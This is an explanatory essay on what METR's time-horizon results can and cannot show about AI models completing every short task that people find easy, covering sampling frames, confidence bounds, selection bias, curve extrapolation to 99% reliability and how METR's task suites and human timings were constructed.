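# What success on sampled short tasks shows about all the tasks people find easy

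## The claim and what it could mean

In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR had assembled a collection of tasks, mostly in software, recorded how long they take people with the right expertise, and tested language models on the same tasks. According to the post, models at the time had an "almost 100% success rate" on tasks that take people less than 4 minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take people more than about 4 hours.

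METR's figure is an average over one collection of tasks. The claim that a model can now do anything a person can do in four minutes is much larger, because it covers every quick task, including the ones nobody has thought of testing. It is easy to move from the first claim to the second without noticing. Further down the same post, METR wrote that the best models "can only reliably complete tasks of up to a few minutes long", this time without mentioning which tasks. In *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a commentary on the study, Second Thoughts complained that many people took it to predict, within five years, an AI able to do anything a person could do remotely in a month. METR itself rejects the broad reading on its running page of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

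The four-minute line dates from early 2025, when the best model in the test was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models have since gone far beyond it on METR's tasks. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. But success on longer tasks in METR's collection still doesn't show how well models do on tasks outside it.

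### Every task, most tasks, or an average

"Models can do four-minute tasks" doesn't specify how many of those tasks a model can do, or how often it succeeds at them. A universal reading is that the model succeeds on every task of that length. A share reading is that it succeeds on at least a stated share of them, such as 99%, though it may fail the rest every time. An average reading is only that attempts on such tasks, taken together, succeed at a stated rate.

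The universal and share readings also require choosing what success rate counts as being able to do a task, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. This rate is the claim's reliability level. A coverage claim is a claim that a model succeeds on all or nearly all the tasks in some group at a given reliability level.

An invented example shows how much the readings can differ. Two models are tested on ten quick office tasks, such as renaming a folder of files, finding a date in an email and adding up a column of expenses. The tenth task is reading the time off a photograph of a clock. Model A always succeeds on the first nine tasks and always fails the tenth. Model B succeeds on each of the ten tasks nine times in ten. These rates are assumed to be exact, so luck plays no part.

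| Claim about the ten tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on every task, at 50% reliability | False | True |
| Succeeds on every task, at 99% reliability | False | False |
| Succeeds on at least 90% of the tasks, at 99% reliability | True | False |
| Succeeds on 90% of attempts, averaged over the tasks | True | True |

Model A's scores make the average claim true and the universal claim false. Both models have the same average, but the difference between them matters to anyone giving them work. Once an office notices Model A's problem with clocks, it can avoid giving it tasks that involve them, whereas Model B can make an error on any task.

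A model with a 50% success rate could always succeed on half the tasks and always fail on the rest, or it could have an even chance on each task. Real models fall between these extremes. GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, succeeds about half the time on METR's tasks that take a human expert a little over two hours. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt for about a third, failed on every attempt for another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

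The idea of measuring general ability in human time is older than METR's study, and its early versions differ in how universal their claims are. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Now* (2016), published by Harvard Business School Publishing, Andrew Ng offered the rule of thumb that AI can probably automate any mental task that takes an ordinary person less than a second of thought. This is close to a universal claim, softened by "probably".

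Richard Ngo gave the idea a more careful form in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Ngo wanted to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an AGI with a scale. He defined a system as a "t-AGI" if, "on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are ...". A 1-minute AGI would have to beat experts at tasks such as answering questions about a short text, looking up facts, or blurring an image in Photoshop. A 1-hour AGI would have to beat them at tasks such as taking exams, writing short articles, and doing most tasks in white-collar jobs. Ngo judged that the systems of 2023 were 1-second AGIs, were close to being 1-minute AGIs, and were a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs.

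Because the definition contains "most" twice, a 1-minute AGI in Ngo's sense can fail at some one-minute tasks and lose to the best experts on the others. It may fail at a good many, since he put no number on "most". His test also compares the model with experts, while METR's checks whether the model completes the task. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) likewise describes AGI as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks.

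The word is not used consistently, though. In the same post, Ngo gave better than even odds that by the end of 2025 neural networks would beat any human on *any* computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in 10 minutes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, went further in a comment under the forum copy of METR's post, supposing that t-AGI means an AI that can do "basically everything" professionals can do in time t or less, as well as they do it and more cheaply. He said explicitly that METR had measured something different, but a reader who sees "t-AGI" and a METR result in separate places could still easily confuse the two.

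### Which tasks, and whose minutes

Every version of the claim is about a task population, meaning all the tasks the claim covers and the weight each one carries. The weights can matter as much as the scores. If half of an office's quick tasks are reading clocks, Model A's average there is 50% instead of 90%, while Model B's is unchanged. Describing the population as "tasks that take four minutes" doesn't specify the weights. One person may weight every kind of task equally, another by how often people do it, and a third by what employers pay for it, and the same model can look excellent under one weighting and mediocre under another.

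Nobody can test a whole population of this kind, so evaluators test a sample. The sampling frame is the list or procedure they use to draw the test tasks. A task outside the frame cannot enter the sample, however large the sample is. If the person who assembled the ten office tasks had worked only from text documents, the tasks would not have included the clock, and Model A would have scored 100%.

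The sampling frame for METR's result is hard to define. In a note on the limitations of its method, METR (2026) conceded that the distribution from which it draws its tasks "is not super well-defined". The full paper, by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), first appeared under the same title as the post, but the version in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has a more specific title, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

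Task length is the time that a person with the relevant skill needs to complete a task, not the time the model takes, which is usually much less. Kwa and colleagues mostly set it by timing several people and taking the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow attempt cannot raise much. Because they left out failed attempts, a task that half the people fail can have the same length as one that everybody finishes.

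That is one reason why a quick task need not be an easy one. Another is expertise. A commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that the physicist Edward Witten could give one-second answers to many questions about string theory that were far beyond any AI of the time, and that a chess grandmaster can judge a position in a second. Such answers are quick only because of years of earlier learning. Ngo replied that if the learning is what matters, the fair comparison is with the learning. He counted a month of original research followed by a quick question as a one-month task, and thought it unfair to the AI to pick out the question alone. This reply preserves his definition, but it means that timing a task is not enough to establish its length, because someone must also decide how much of the preparation to count.

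A small experiment by Kwa and colleagues shows how much that decision can matter. They took several real maintenance jobs from one of METR's code repositories and, for each job they could time, compared the people who maintained the code with outside contractors. The simplest job for the maintainers was to write plain comments in ten files. It took them less than five minutes, but it took a contractor 93 minutes. Three AI models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) never completed it in 30 runs. If the task is measured by the maintainers' time, these failures are a counterexample to any claim that the models can do all five-minute tasks, but if it is measured by the contractor's time, they are unsurprising. Kwa and colleagues preferred the contractor's time because it fitted the models' results on the other tasks better. That choice is sensible for predicting success rates, but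 it
removes an awkward case for the claim about everything people find quick only by changing how the task is measured.

Long tasks can also be easy. A clerk might take a week to type out a thick handwritten ledger, even though each line is easy. METR does not count such work as long. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its prototype of a long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

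The tasks in the broad claim are therefore best described as human-easy, meaning that a suitably skilled person completes them quickly and reliably. This definition leaves open whose completion times to count and how many minutes qualify as "quickly". Studies choose different cut-offs.

### The time horizon

METR's headline number for each model is its time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. To find it, METR runs the model several times on each task, records success or failure, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length:

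p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the predicted probability that the model completes a task, t is the task's length in human time, and the horizon h is the length at which the model has an even chance of success. The difference log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of times the task's length would have to double to reach the horizon, and it is negative for tasks longer than the horizon. The logistic function converts β times this difference into a probability. β is the steepness, and halving a task's length multiplies the odds of success by exp(β). METR writes the logarithm without a base, but another base would only rescale β.

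Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate p as h × 2^(−ln(p/(1−p))/β), where ln is the natural logarithm. Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that models' 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than their 50% horizons. These figures give a β of about 0.6. The curve then gives a success rate of about 90% on four-minute tasks, 97% on one-minute tasks and 99% on fifteen-second tasks. A model can therefore have a combined score close to 100% on tasks under four minutes and still fail one in ten of those near the four-minute mark. The combined score depends heavily on how many of the tasks take seconds and how many take minutes.

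The method comes from educational testing, where item response theory estimates how hard an exam question is from people's answers to it. Kwa and colleagues instead fixed each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of the time it takes a human, and estimated only h and β for each model. Length is the only fact about a task in the formula, so two six-minute tasks get the same predicted probability of success even if the model always does one and never does the other. A horizon therefore supports only the average reading of the claim, and even a very large h doesn't show that the model can do every short task.

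The curve is also least reliable on very short tasks. It predicts near-certain success there, but METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. Those few failures flatten the whole curve, because a failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success counts heavily against the fit. The curve has only two adjustable parameters per model, so correcting its predictions for short tasks also changes its predictions for long ones.

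METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, which in March 2026 had the longest 50% horizon of any model METR had measured, about 12 hours. It altered the data so that the model succeeded on every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, while the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. The model's actual failures on some of these short tasks had therefore accounted for part of its 12-hour horizon.

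## What a sample can show in principle

Claude Opus 4.6 failed some of the short tasks in METR's suite. Suppose that a model passed every task in an ideal test, in which the evaluator had a complete list of the tasks the claim covers, drew some at random, ran the model once on each and scored every run correctly. Real evaluations don't meet these conditions, so they leave uncertain everything that the ideal test does.

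### A perfect score on a random sample

Let q be the model's failure rate over the whole list and n the number of tasks in the sample. The model succeeds on a randomly drawn task with probability 1 − q, so on a long list its chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any q that would have made a perfect score less than 5% likely. The highest failure rate they cannot rule out solves (1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives

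q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n for samples of more than about 30 tasks. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three and use it when nobody in a drug trial has suffered a particular side effect. Seeing no cases only limits how common the side effect can be. As *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns, it doesn't show that the drug never causes it.

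METR's suite includes 66 very short software tasks. If these were a random sample from a longer list, a perfect score on them would still allow, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of up to 4.4% on that list. Lowering that limit to 1% takes a perfect score on about 300 tasks. A perfect score on ten tasks, as in the office example, rules out only failure rates above 26%. A model that fails one task in a hundred has a 52% chance of a perfect score on 66 tasks and a 5% chance on 300.

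Requiring more confidence or observing even one failure raises these bounds substantially. The formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* works for other confidence levels, and at 99% confidence a perfect score on 300 tasks is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%. At the usual 95%, a single failure among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

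Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who co-wrote the time-horizon study, also gave the figure of 300 in METR's January 2026 note on limitations. He wrote that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each time bucket (range of task lengths). He didn't derive the figure, but it matches the number of tasks at which the bound for a perfect score reaches 1%. If each bucket covered one doubling of task length, the range from one second to a little over four minutes would contain eight buckets and need 2,400 tasks. METR's whole suite had about 230 in early 2026, for lengths from one second to more than 20 hours.

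Kwa's other condition is that label noise, the share of test tasks whose scoring or specification is wrong, must be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks are impossible to pass, even a flawless model scores only 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. Even 1% is too high, because a set of 300 tasks would then contain three broken ones on average. At 0.1%, about one such set in four would still contain at least one. Evaluators can inspect the tasks a model fails and throw out the broken ones, but this misses errors in the model's favor, such as a scoring script that accepts wrong answers.

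People wouldn't reliably get a perfect score either. METR mentions research that puts human failure rates on trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100. Someone who fails one task in 200 on average has a 22% chance of getting through 300 without an error. With one run per task, an occasional slip looks the same as a failure on a kind of task the model can't do at all.

### Repeated runs and related tasks

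Rerunning the model on a task it has failed helps distinguish slips from real gaps in ability. For most other purposes, testing more tasks is much more useful than repeating the same ones. Three hundred successes on one task show that the model is reliable at that task, but leave all the others untested.

How much repeats are worth depends on how evenly the model's failures are spread. Let p be its success rate on a particular task. If an evaluator draws n tasks at random and runs the model k times on each, the variance of the average score is

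Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nk)

where Var(p) is the variance of p across tasks and E means the average across tasks. The first term comes from differences between tasks, and the second from luck within a task. Extra runs reduce only the second. Model B in the office example succeeds nine times in ten on every task, so the first term is zero and a repeat is as useful as a new task. Model A always gets the same result on a given task, so the second term is zero and repeats add nothing.

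GPT-5 was somewhere in between on METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, with a three-way split between constant success, constant failure and mixed results. If it had an even chance on each task in the mixed third, METR's six runs per task on 100 tasks of this length would estimate its success rate about as precisely as single runs on 138 different tasks. No number of repeats on those 100 tasks could give a more precise estimate than single runs on 150.

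Counting every run as a separate task therefore makes a result look more precise than it is. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing model evaluations, cites work showing that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated sampling of the same item. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, a result whose standard error triples is only as precise as one from a ninth as many independent runs.

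Claims that specify a reliability level do require many repeated runs of each task. By the same bound as before, showing that a model succeeds at one task at least 99% of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure. Doing this for 300 tasks would take about 90,000 runs, whereas METR's full evaluation of a model takes about 1,000.

Related tasks cause a milder version of the same problem. METR's tasks come in about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks each. When METR fits its curve, it divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so 16 related tasks count as much as four unrelated ones. This is a compromise between counting them as 16 tasks and counting them as one. Suppose a model passed every task in a random sample with 230 tasks in 80 families. If all the results were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1.3%. If the model always passed or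 failed all the tasks in a family together, there would be only 80 independent results, and the bound would be 3.7%. This is why Kwa's 300 tasks have to be highly diverse.

### Tasks outside the frame

So far, every task on the list could have entered the sample. Suppose instead that the sampling frame contains only a share c of the population, by weight, and that testing has shown the failure rate inside the frame to be at most u. Outside the frame nobody has tested anything, so the failure rate there could be as high as 100%. The overall failure rate could then reach

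cu + (1 − c)

If the frame covers 90% of the population and the failure rate inside it is at most 1%, the overall failure rate is at most 10.9%. That is 0.9% from inside the frame plus 10% if the model fails every task outside it. More testing inside the frame can remove only the 0.9%. Model A is an example of this worst case, because it was tested only on text documents and always fails the clock task, which is outside the frame. If reading clocks makes up half the office's quick tasks, the frame covers only 50% of them and the bound is above 50%.

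The worst case is often too pessimistic, because tasks outside the frame may resemble those inside it, but that resemblance is an extra assumption that needs its own evidence. Tasks are often outside a frame for reasons that also affect how well models do on them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes it easy for AI companies to train models on similar tasks. METR therefore expects benchmarks in general to be easier than real tasks from the same domain.

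The choice of frame can greatly affect the result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that if METR had chosen chess as its domain, a similar analysis would have given the AI systems of the early 1990s time horizons of hours or days. Epoch acknowledged that the calculation relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and human time. Still, a chess program's victories would not have shown that it could do an hour of office work.

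### When solvable tasks are more likely to be chosen

Tasks inside the frame can also have unequal chances of entering the sample. Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave an exact formula for the error of a sample average, however someone collected the sample:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes across the population. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. For a test of an AI model, it is the correlation, across all tasks in the population, between whether a task is in the sample and whether the model can do it. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the sample is selected.

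Suppose a model can do 90% of a million quick tasks, and an evaluator tests it on 300 of them. Then f is 0.0003, the square root is about 57.7, and σ is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. If ρ is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 57.7 × 0.3 = 0.087, or nearly 9 percentage points. The model succeeds on about 296 of the 300 tasks, so its success rate appears to be 98.7%.

A correlation of only 0.005 can make a large sample far less accurate than a random sample of the same size. Meng estimated a correlation of about this size, with the opposite sign, for people reporting in a survey before the 2016 US election that they would vote for Donald Trump. He calculated that, with that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people would be no more accurate than those from a random sample of about 400. By the same reasoning, the 300 tasks in the example are no more informative than a random sample of 12.

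A correlation of 0.005 is large here, because ρ cannot get far from zero when the sample is a tiny part of the population. In this example it cannot exceed 0.0058, which it would reach only if the model could do every task in the sample. The table gives the same example at several strengths of selection.

| Chance that a solvable task enters the sample, compared with an unsolvable one | ρ | Score on the sample |
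|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 | 90% |
| Twice as high | 0.0027 | 94.7% |
| About eight times as high | 0.005 | 98.7% |
| Only solvable tasks enter | 0.0058 | 100% |

An eightfold difference is a strong bias, but it is conceivable when whole kinds of task, such as those involving a phone call, cannot enter the sample. Even a twofold difference roughly halves the apparent failure rate.

Collecting more tasks in the same way doesn't solve the problem. With 3,000 tasks and the same eightfold difference, the score would still be about 98.7% and ρ would rise to about 0.016, but the usual error bars would be about a third as wide. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

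For METR's tasks, it isn't even clear whether ρ is positive or negative. According to Kwa's note, METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years, which would make the models look worse than they are. But a computer can score most of the tasks, and AI companies train their models extensively on tasks of that kind, which would make the models look better than they are. We can't tell from the test results which effect is stronger, because they cover only the tasks METR selected. Meng could calculate ρ for 2016 because the election showed how people had voted, but nobody has a comparable count for quick tasks.

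*Big data, big problems* (2021) replies to researchers who had applied Meng's framework to large surveys. It objects that ρ covers only selection errors and doesn't help to judge whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. Both objections also matter for AI tests. ρ leaves out label noise, for example. And if the selection bias stays about the same from one model to the next, the scores can correctly show that models are improving even though every score is too high.

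### Why "every" is a different kind of claim

These bounds apply to shares and averages, and the claim that a model can do every task is much harder to support. Suppose a model can do all but one of the million tasks. A random sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including the exception, and an evaluator would have to test 950,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of finding it. If people keep inventing new tasks, no finite sample can prove the claim.

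One reliable failure is enough to refute the claim that a model can do every short task people find easy. The failure has to be reliable because a model that usually succeeds at a task can still fail once. Suppose the claim is that the model succeeds at least half the time on every such task. Five failures in five runs on a task chosen in advance would be fairly strong evidence against it, since a model with an even chance of success would fail all five about 3% of the time. The evaluator also has to check that the scoring is correct and that skilled people find the task quick and easy.

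How confident someone should be that a model can do every task, after seeing it succeed on a sample, depends mostly on what they believed before the test. Suppose there are a million tasks, and a person starts out considering every possible number of solvable tasks, from none to a million, equally likely. After 300 successes in a row, they should give the model a 301/302 chance (99.7%) of succeeding on the next task, but only a 301/1,000,001 chance (0.03%) of being able to do them all. Suppose a second person starts by giving a 50% chance to the model being able to do everything, and spreads the other 50% evenly over the same possibilities. After the same 300 successes, this person should be 99.7% sure that the model can do everything.

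The second person can justify such a high starting belief only with a premise that connects the untested tasks to the tested ones. For time horizons, the obvious candidate is that a model's chance of success depends only on task length.

If this premise were true, all four-minute tasks would have the same success rate, so the average over a few of them would be the rate for each one. The average, share and universal readings would then be equivalent, and a model like Model A could not exist if the ten tasks took equally long. The sampling frame wouldn't matter, because four-minute software tasks would be as informative about four-minute legal tasks as the legal tasks themselves. If success also never became less likely as tasks got shorter, the success rate at four minutes would be the minimum for all shorter tasks. Even then, a model with a 99% success rate would fail one attempt in a hundred.

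Two tasks of the same length would refute the premise if a model reliably completed one and reliably failed the other. GPT-5's split results on tasks of similar length already suggest that such pairs exist, and METR itself calls human time a "very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for a model.

METR's method needs a weaker premise, that the time a task takes people strongly predicts whether a model succeeds at it. In its 2025 comparison of domains, METR excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if, for more than half the models, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. A benchmark that passes this test can support predictions about average success on similar tasks, but not a claim about every task, because a strong trend can have exceptions.

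The trend may also weaken as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, METR found that length seemed to predict success well for GPT-4 Turbo but poorly for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The data were noisy, but they suggest a strong model's few remaining failures may have little to do with length, and those are the failures that matter for a claim about every task.

A more plausible premise is that success depends on both the length and the kind of task, but then each kind needs its own sample for each time bucket. With ten kinds of task and eight time buckets, 300 tasks per combination would come to 24,000. Someone would still have to show that tasks of the same kind are alike in what affects success.

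Even if AI could do every short task, it might not be able to do long ones. People can in principle split long tasks into short ones, but Epoch AI noted that each piece depends on context from the others. Epoch therefore considered it absurd to argue that automating every one-second task would automate the whole economy.

### Extending the curve to 99%

METR's formula gives a task length for any success rate, including rates that nobody has measured, so a fitted curve can seem to make up for a shortage of test tasks. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes, assuming a β of 0.6, which METR gives as the rough average for its original suite. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, and dividing it by 0.6 gives about 7.7, the number of times the 12 hours must be halved.

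That number comes from the formula, and nobody has tested it by giving the model hundreds of tasks of about that length to see whether it fails 1% of them. It also depends heavily on how steep the curve is. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. This implies a shallower curve than one with a β of 0.6, and a 99% horizon of only about 20 seconds. The table compares these two results with two more that follow from METR's alternative analyses of the same model.

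| Basis for the calculation | 50% horizon | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| β of 0.6 | 12 hours | 3.5 minutes |
| Opus 4.6's own 50% and 80% horizons | 12 hours | 20 seconds |
| One steepness for all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Opus 4.6's own steepness, with every failure on tasks under 15 minutes changed to a success | 9 hours | about 4 minutes |

METR found that using one steepness for all models best predicted results on task families it had held back from the fit. That is some reason to prefer two minutes to 20 seconds. But the comparison covered tasks of every length, so it is only weak evidence about the 99% end of the curve.

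Epoch AI made a similar calculation in 2025 for a model with a 50% horizon of one hour. Going from a 50% to an 80% success rate multiplies the odds of success by four, and in METR's results it also divided the horizon by about four. Epoch reasoned that going from 50% to 99%, which multiplies the odds by about 100, should divide the horizon by about 100, to less than a minute. With a β of 0.6, the result is 18 seconds. Epoch called this a "naive extrapolation" and repeated METR's warning that there is too little good data at such high success rates.

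Epoch also considered whether it is fair to expect 99% success from a model when the people in METR's study completed only about half the hour-long tasks. It thought its point stood, mainly because many of the human failures had causes that don't apply to models, such as boredom or a payment scheme that encouraged people to guess or give up early. The objection is weak for very short tasks, since people completed nearly all the tasks that took about four seconds.

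The shape of the curve is uncertain too. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Toby Ord discusses Gus Hamilton's comparison of METR's logistic curve with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for modelling how long things last before they fail. Hamilton found that the two fit METR's data about equally well, with the logistic curve slightly ahead, but the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

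METR says it doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, which would have to be very short, and the results would be much more sensitive to broken tasks and choices of method. It expects the true 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, but even if it does, the current 99% horizon is still unknown.

### Tasks without a list

The calculations with random samples all assumed a complete list of tasks to draw from. No such list exists for "everything a person can do in four minutes". Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that this is a basic problem for any benchmark presented as a measure of general ability. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. The museum's last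 door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside.

Raji and colleagues thought the best-known benchmarks of the time had similarly arbitrary contents. GLUE, a collection of language tests, started from 30 proposals that its creators gathered in an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped some for practical reasons such as licensing problems and awkward formats. ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, took its categories from an existing English-language dictionary database, and about 45% of its images came from the United States. Raji and colleagues called such collections "samples of convenience" and argued that enlarging them wouldn't help. One reason, which follows from Meng's formula, is that a larger collection put together in the same way can keep the same bias.

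There is no natural way to count or weight tasks either. Answering email could count as one task or a thousand, and dividing one kind of work more finely gives it more weight in any average over tasks. The boundaries of a task are also unclear. Writing a reply may take a person three minutes, but only because they already know their schedule and what the other person said last week. Epoch AI listed several such emails that AI systems could not have answered without this kind of information. An evaluator who puts all of it into the prompt creates a different, and probably easier, task.

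Tasks also need different levels of reliability. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who said that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but that deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat may need 99% or more. An average over both kinds of task hides this difference.

This argument is strong against claims about general ability, but it doesn't rule out coverage claims about a specified population of tasks. Raji and colleagues themselves recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks in a particular context. An office could list every quick request its staff received in September, weight the requests by how often they came up, and draw 300 at random. If a model completed all of them and the scoring was correct, the office could say with 95% confidence that the model's failure rate on September's requests was at most about 1%. This result wouldn't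 apply to other offices, and it would apply to October only if the work stayed much the same.

The claim that a model can do all the tasks people find easy can still be partly tested without a list of those tasks. Anyone who thinks of a new task can time several skilled people on it to check that it counts as easy, then run the model on it several times. This can establish a counterexample, but it isn't enough to estimate how common counterexamples are.

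## Test suites with timed humans

METR timed people on most of the tasks it gives to models, so its collection is the natural source of evidence about quick tasks. The original March 2025 version had 170 tasks in three suites, all METR's own.

### Where the short tasks come from

The shortest tasks are in SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), a suite of 66 single-step tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. Kwa and colleagues created it for the time-horizon study to measure models from before 2023. One three-second task is to pick the shell script, a file of commands for the computer to run, from run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. A developer recognises it from the file ending, and a random guess is right a quarter of the time.

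HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) contributed 97 tasks, ranging in length from 1 minute to 30 hours. Its one-minute tasks include looking up simple facts on Wikipedia. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Another, which takes just under an hour, is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script that does it. RE-Bench contributed seven difficult machine-learning engineering tasks. METR assigned all seven a length of eight hours, so they affect the results for short tasks only through the fitted curve.

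*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes its SWAA tasks, which take under a minute, as measures of knowledge that software engineers need. It puts the easiest meaningful step of a real software project at about ten minutes. SWAA tasks are therefore closer to quiz questions than to small jobs. A model could answer every question correctly and still fail at a two-minute job that involves opening a program, finding the right file and changing one line.

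METR also limited all three suites to tasks that a computer can score, that have complete instructions, and that don't require knowing a particular project or talking to anyone. These rules make results fair and repeatable, but they exclude many of the quick things people do at work, such as asking a colleague which draft is current or deciding whether a reply sounds rude. The original suite used only part of HCAST, and METR added more HCAST tasks later, once they had passed its quality checks.

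A combined score for all tasks under four minutes probably consists mostly of SWAA results. The original suite had 66 SWAA tasks of up to 30 seconds, no tasks between 30 seconds and 1 minute, and 14 of eight hours or more. That leaves 90 tasks between 1 minute and 8 hours, a range of about nine doublings. If METR had spread them evenly across those doublings, about 20 would have been between 1 and 4 minutes long, and about 50 between 1 and 30 minutes. The real spread may be quite different, but with 66 SWAA tasks and 20 longer ones, a model could pass every SWAA task, fail a tenth of the longer ones, and still score 98%.

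The logistic curve fitted the original results fairly well overall, but Kwa and colleagues noted a jump in success rates between the SWAA tasks, which all take under a minute, and the HCAST tasks, which all take longer. If length alone determined success, the rates should change smoothly from one suite to the other. The jump suggests that models' near-perfect scores on the shortest tasks depend partly on the kind of task. One obvious difference is that a SWAA task needs a single step, while many HCAST tasks need a series of actions in which an early mistake can spoil the rest.

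### How METR timed people

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. Most had attended universities ranked in the world's top 100. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asked them to finish as quickly as possible. For the original study, the professionals made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

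People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at SWAA tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR used only the successful attempts to set task lengths. In METR's January 2026 note, Kwa explained that people often failed for reasons that had nothing to do with the task. He added that METR's task lengths would increase if it treated a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes more than X hours. METR had no usable human times for 21 HCAST tasks, so it relied on researchers' estimates.

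Professionals failed 13 of their attempts at SWAA tasks, or about 5%, even though each task takes at most half a minute. That is at least five times the error rate of 1 in 200 to 1 in 100 that METR cites for people doing trivial tasks. The instruction to hurry may explain some of the failures. Others may come from ambiguous tasks, which add label noise, or from tasks that required knowledge some of the professionals lacked. A task that many professionals get wrong isn't human-easy. Whatever the reason, SWAA is a weak basis for claims about 99% reliability if skilled people reached only 95% on it.

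METR has too few human attempts at any single task to show that people complete it reliably. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians, puts the typical number at about four per task. Even if all four people succeeded, the bound for a perfect score would allow a human failure rate of up to 53%. METR's times can therefore show that a task is quick for those who finish it, but whether people finish it reliably, which the definition of human-easy also requires, remains largely untested.

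Nguyen and Fithian point out that the choice of weights also determines what is being predicted. Weighting all tasks equally is right for predicting results on a task drawn at random from the suite, while weighting all families equally is right for a family drawn at random. METR's rule, which divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, falls between the two. Someone deciding whether to hand their quick tasks to a model would want more weight on the tasks that people do more often, but none of these rules does that.

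### The quality of the shortest tasks

Kwa conceded in METR's January note that SWAA is of lower quality than some easy benchmarks outside software, such as GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. He thought this was acceptable because METR mainly wanted to measure how fast time horizons grow. The earliest models could do almost none of the other tasks, so the error bars on the long-run trend would be very wide without SWAA. Including it lets METR at least place those models on the chart, and Kwa argued that whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 or 3 seconds makes little difference to the slope.

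A rough calculation supports him. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025). The increase is about 11 doublings if GPT-2's true horizon was 3 seconds, and nearly 14 if it was half a second. A sixfold error in GPT-2's horizon would therefore change the doubling time calculated from these two models by about a fifth, which is about the size of the study's margin of error for it.

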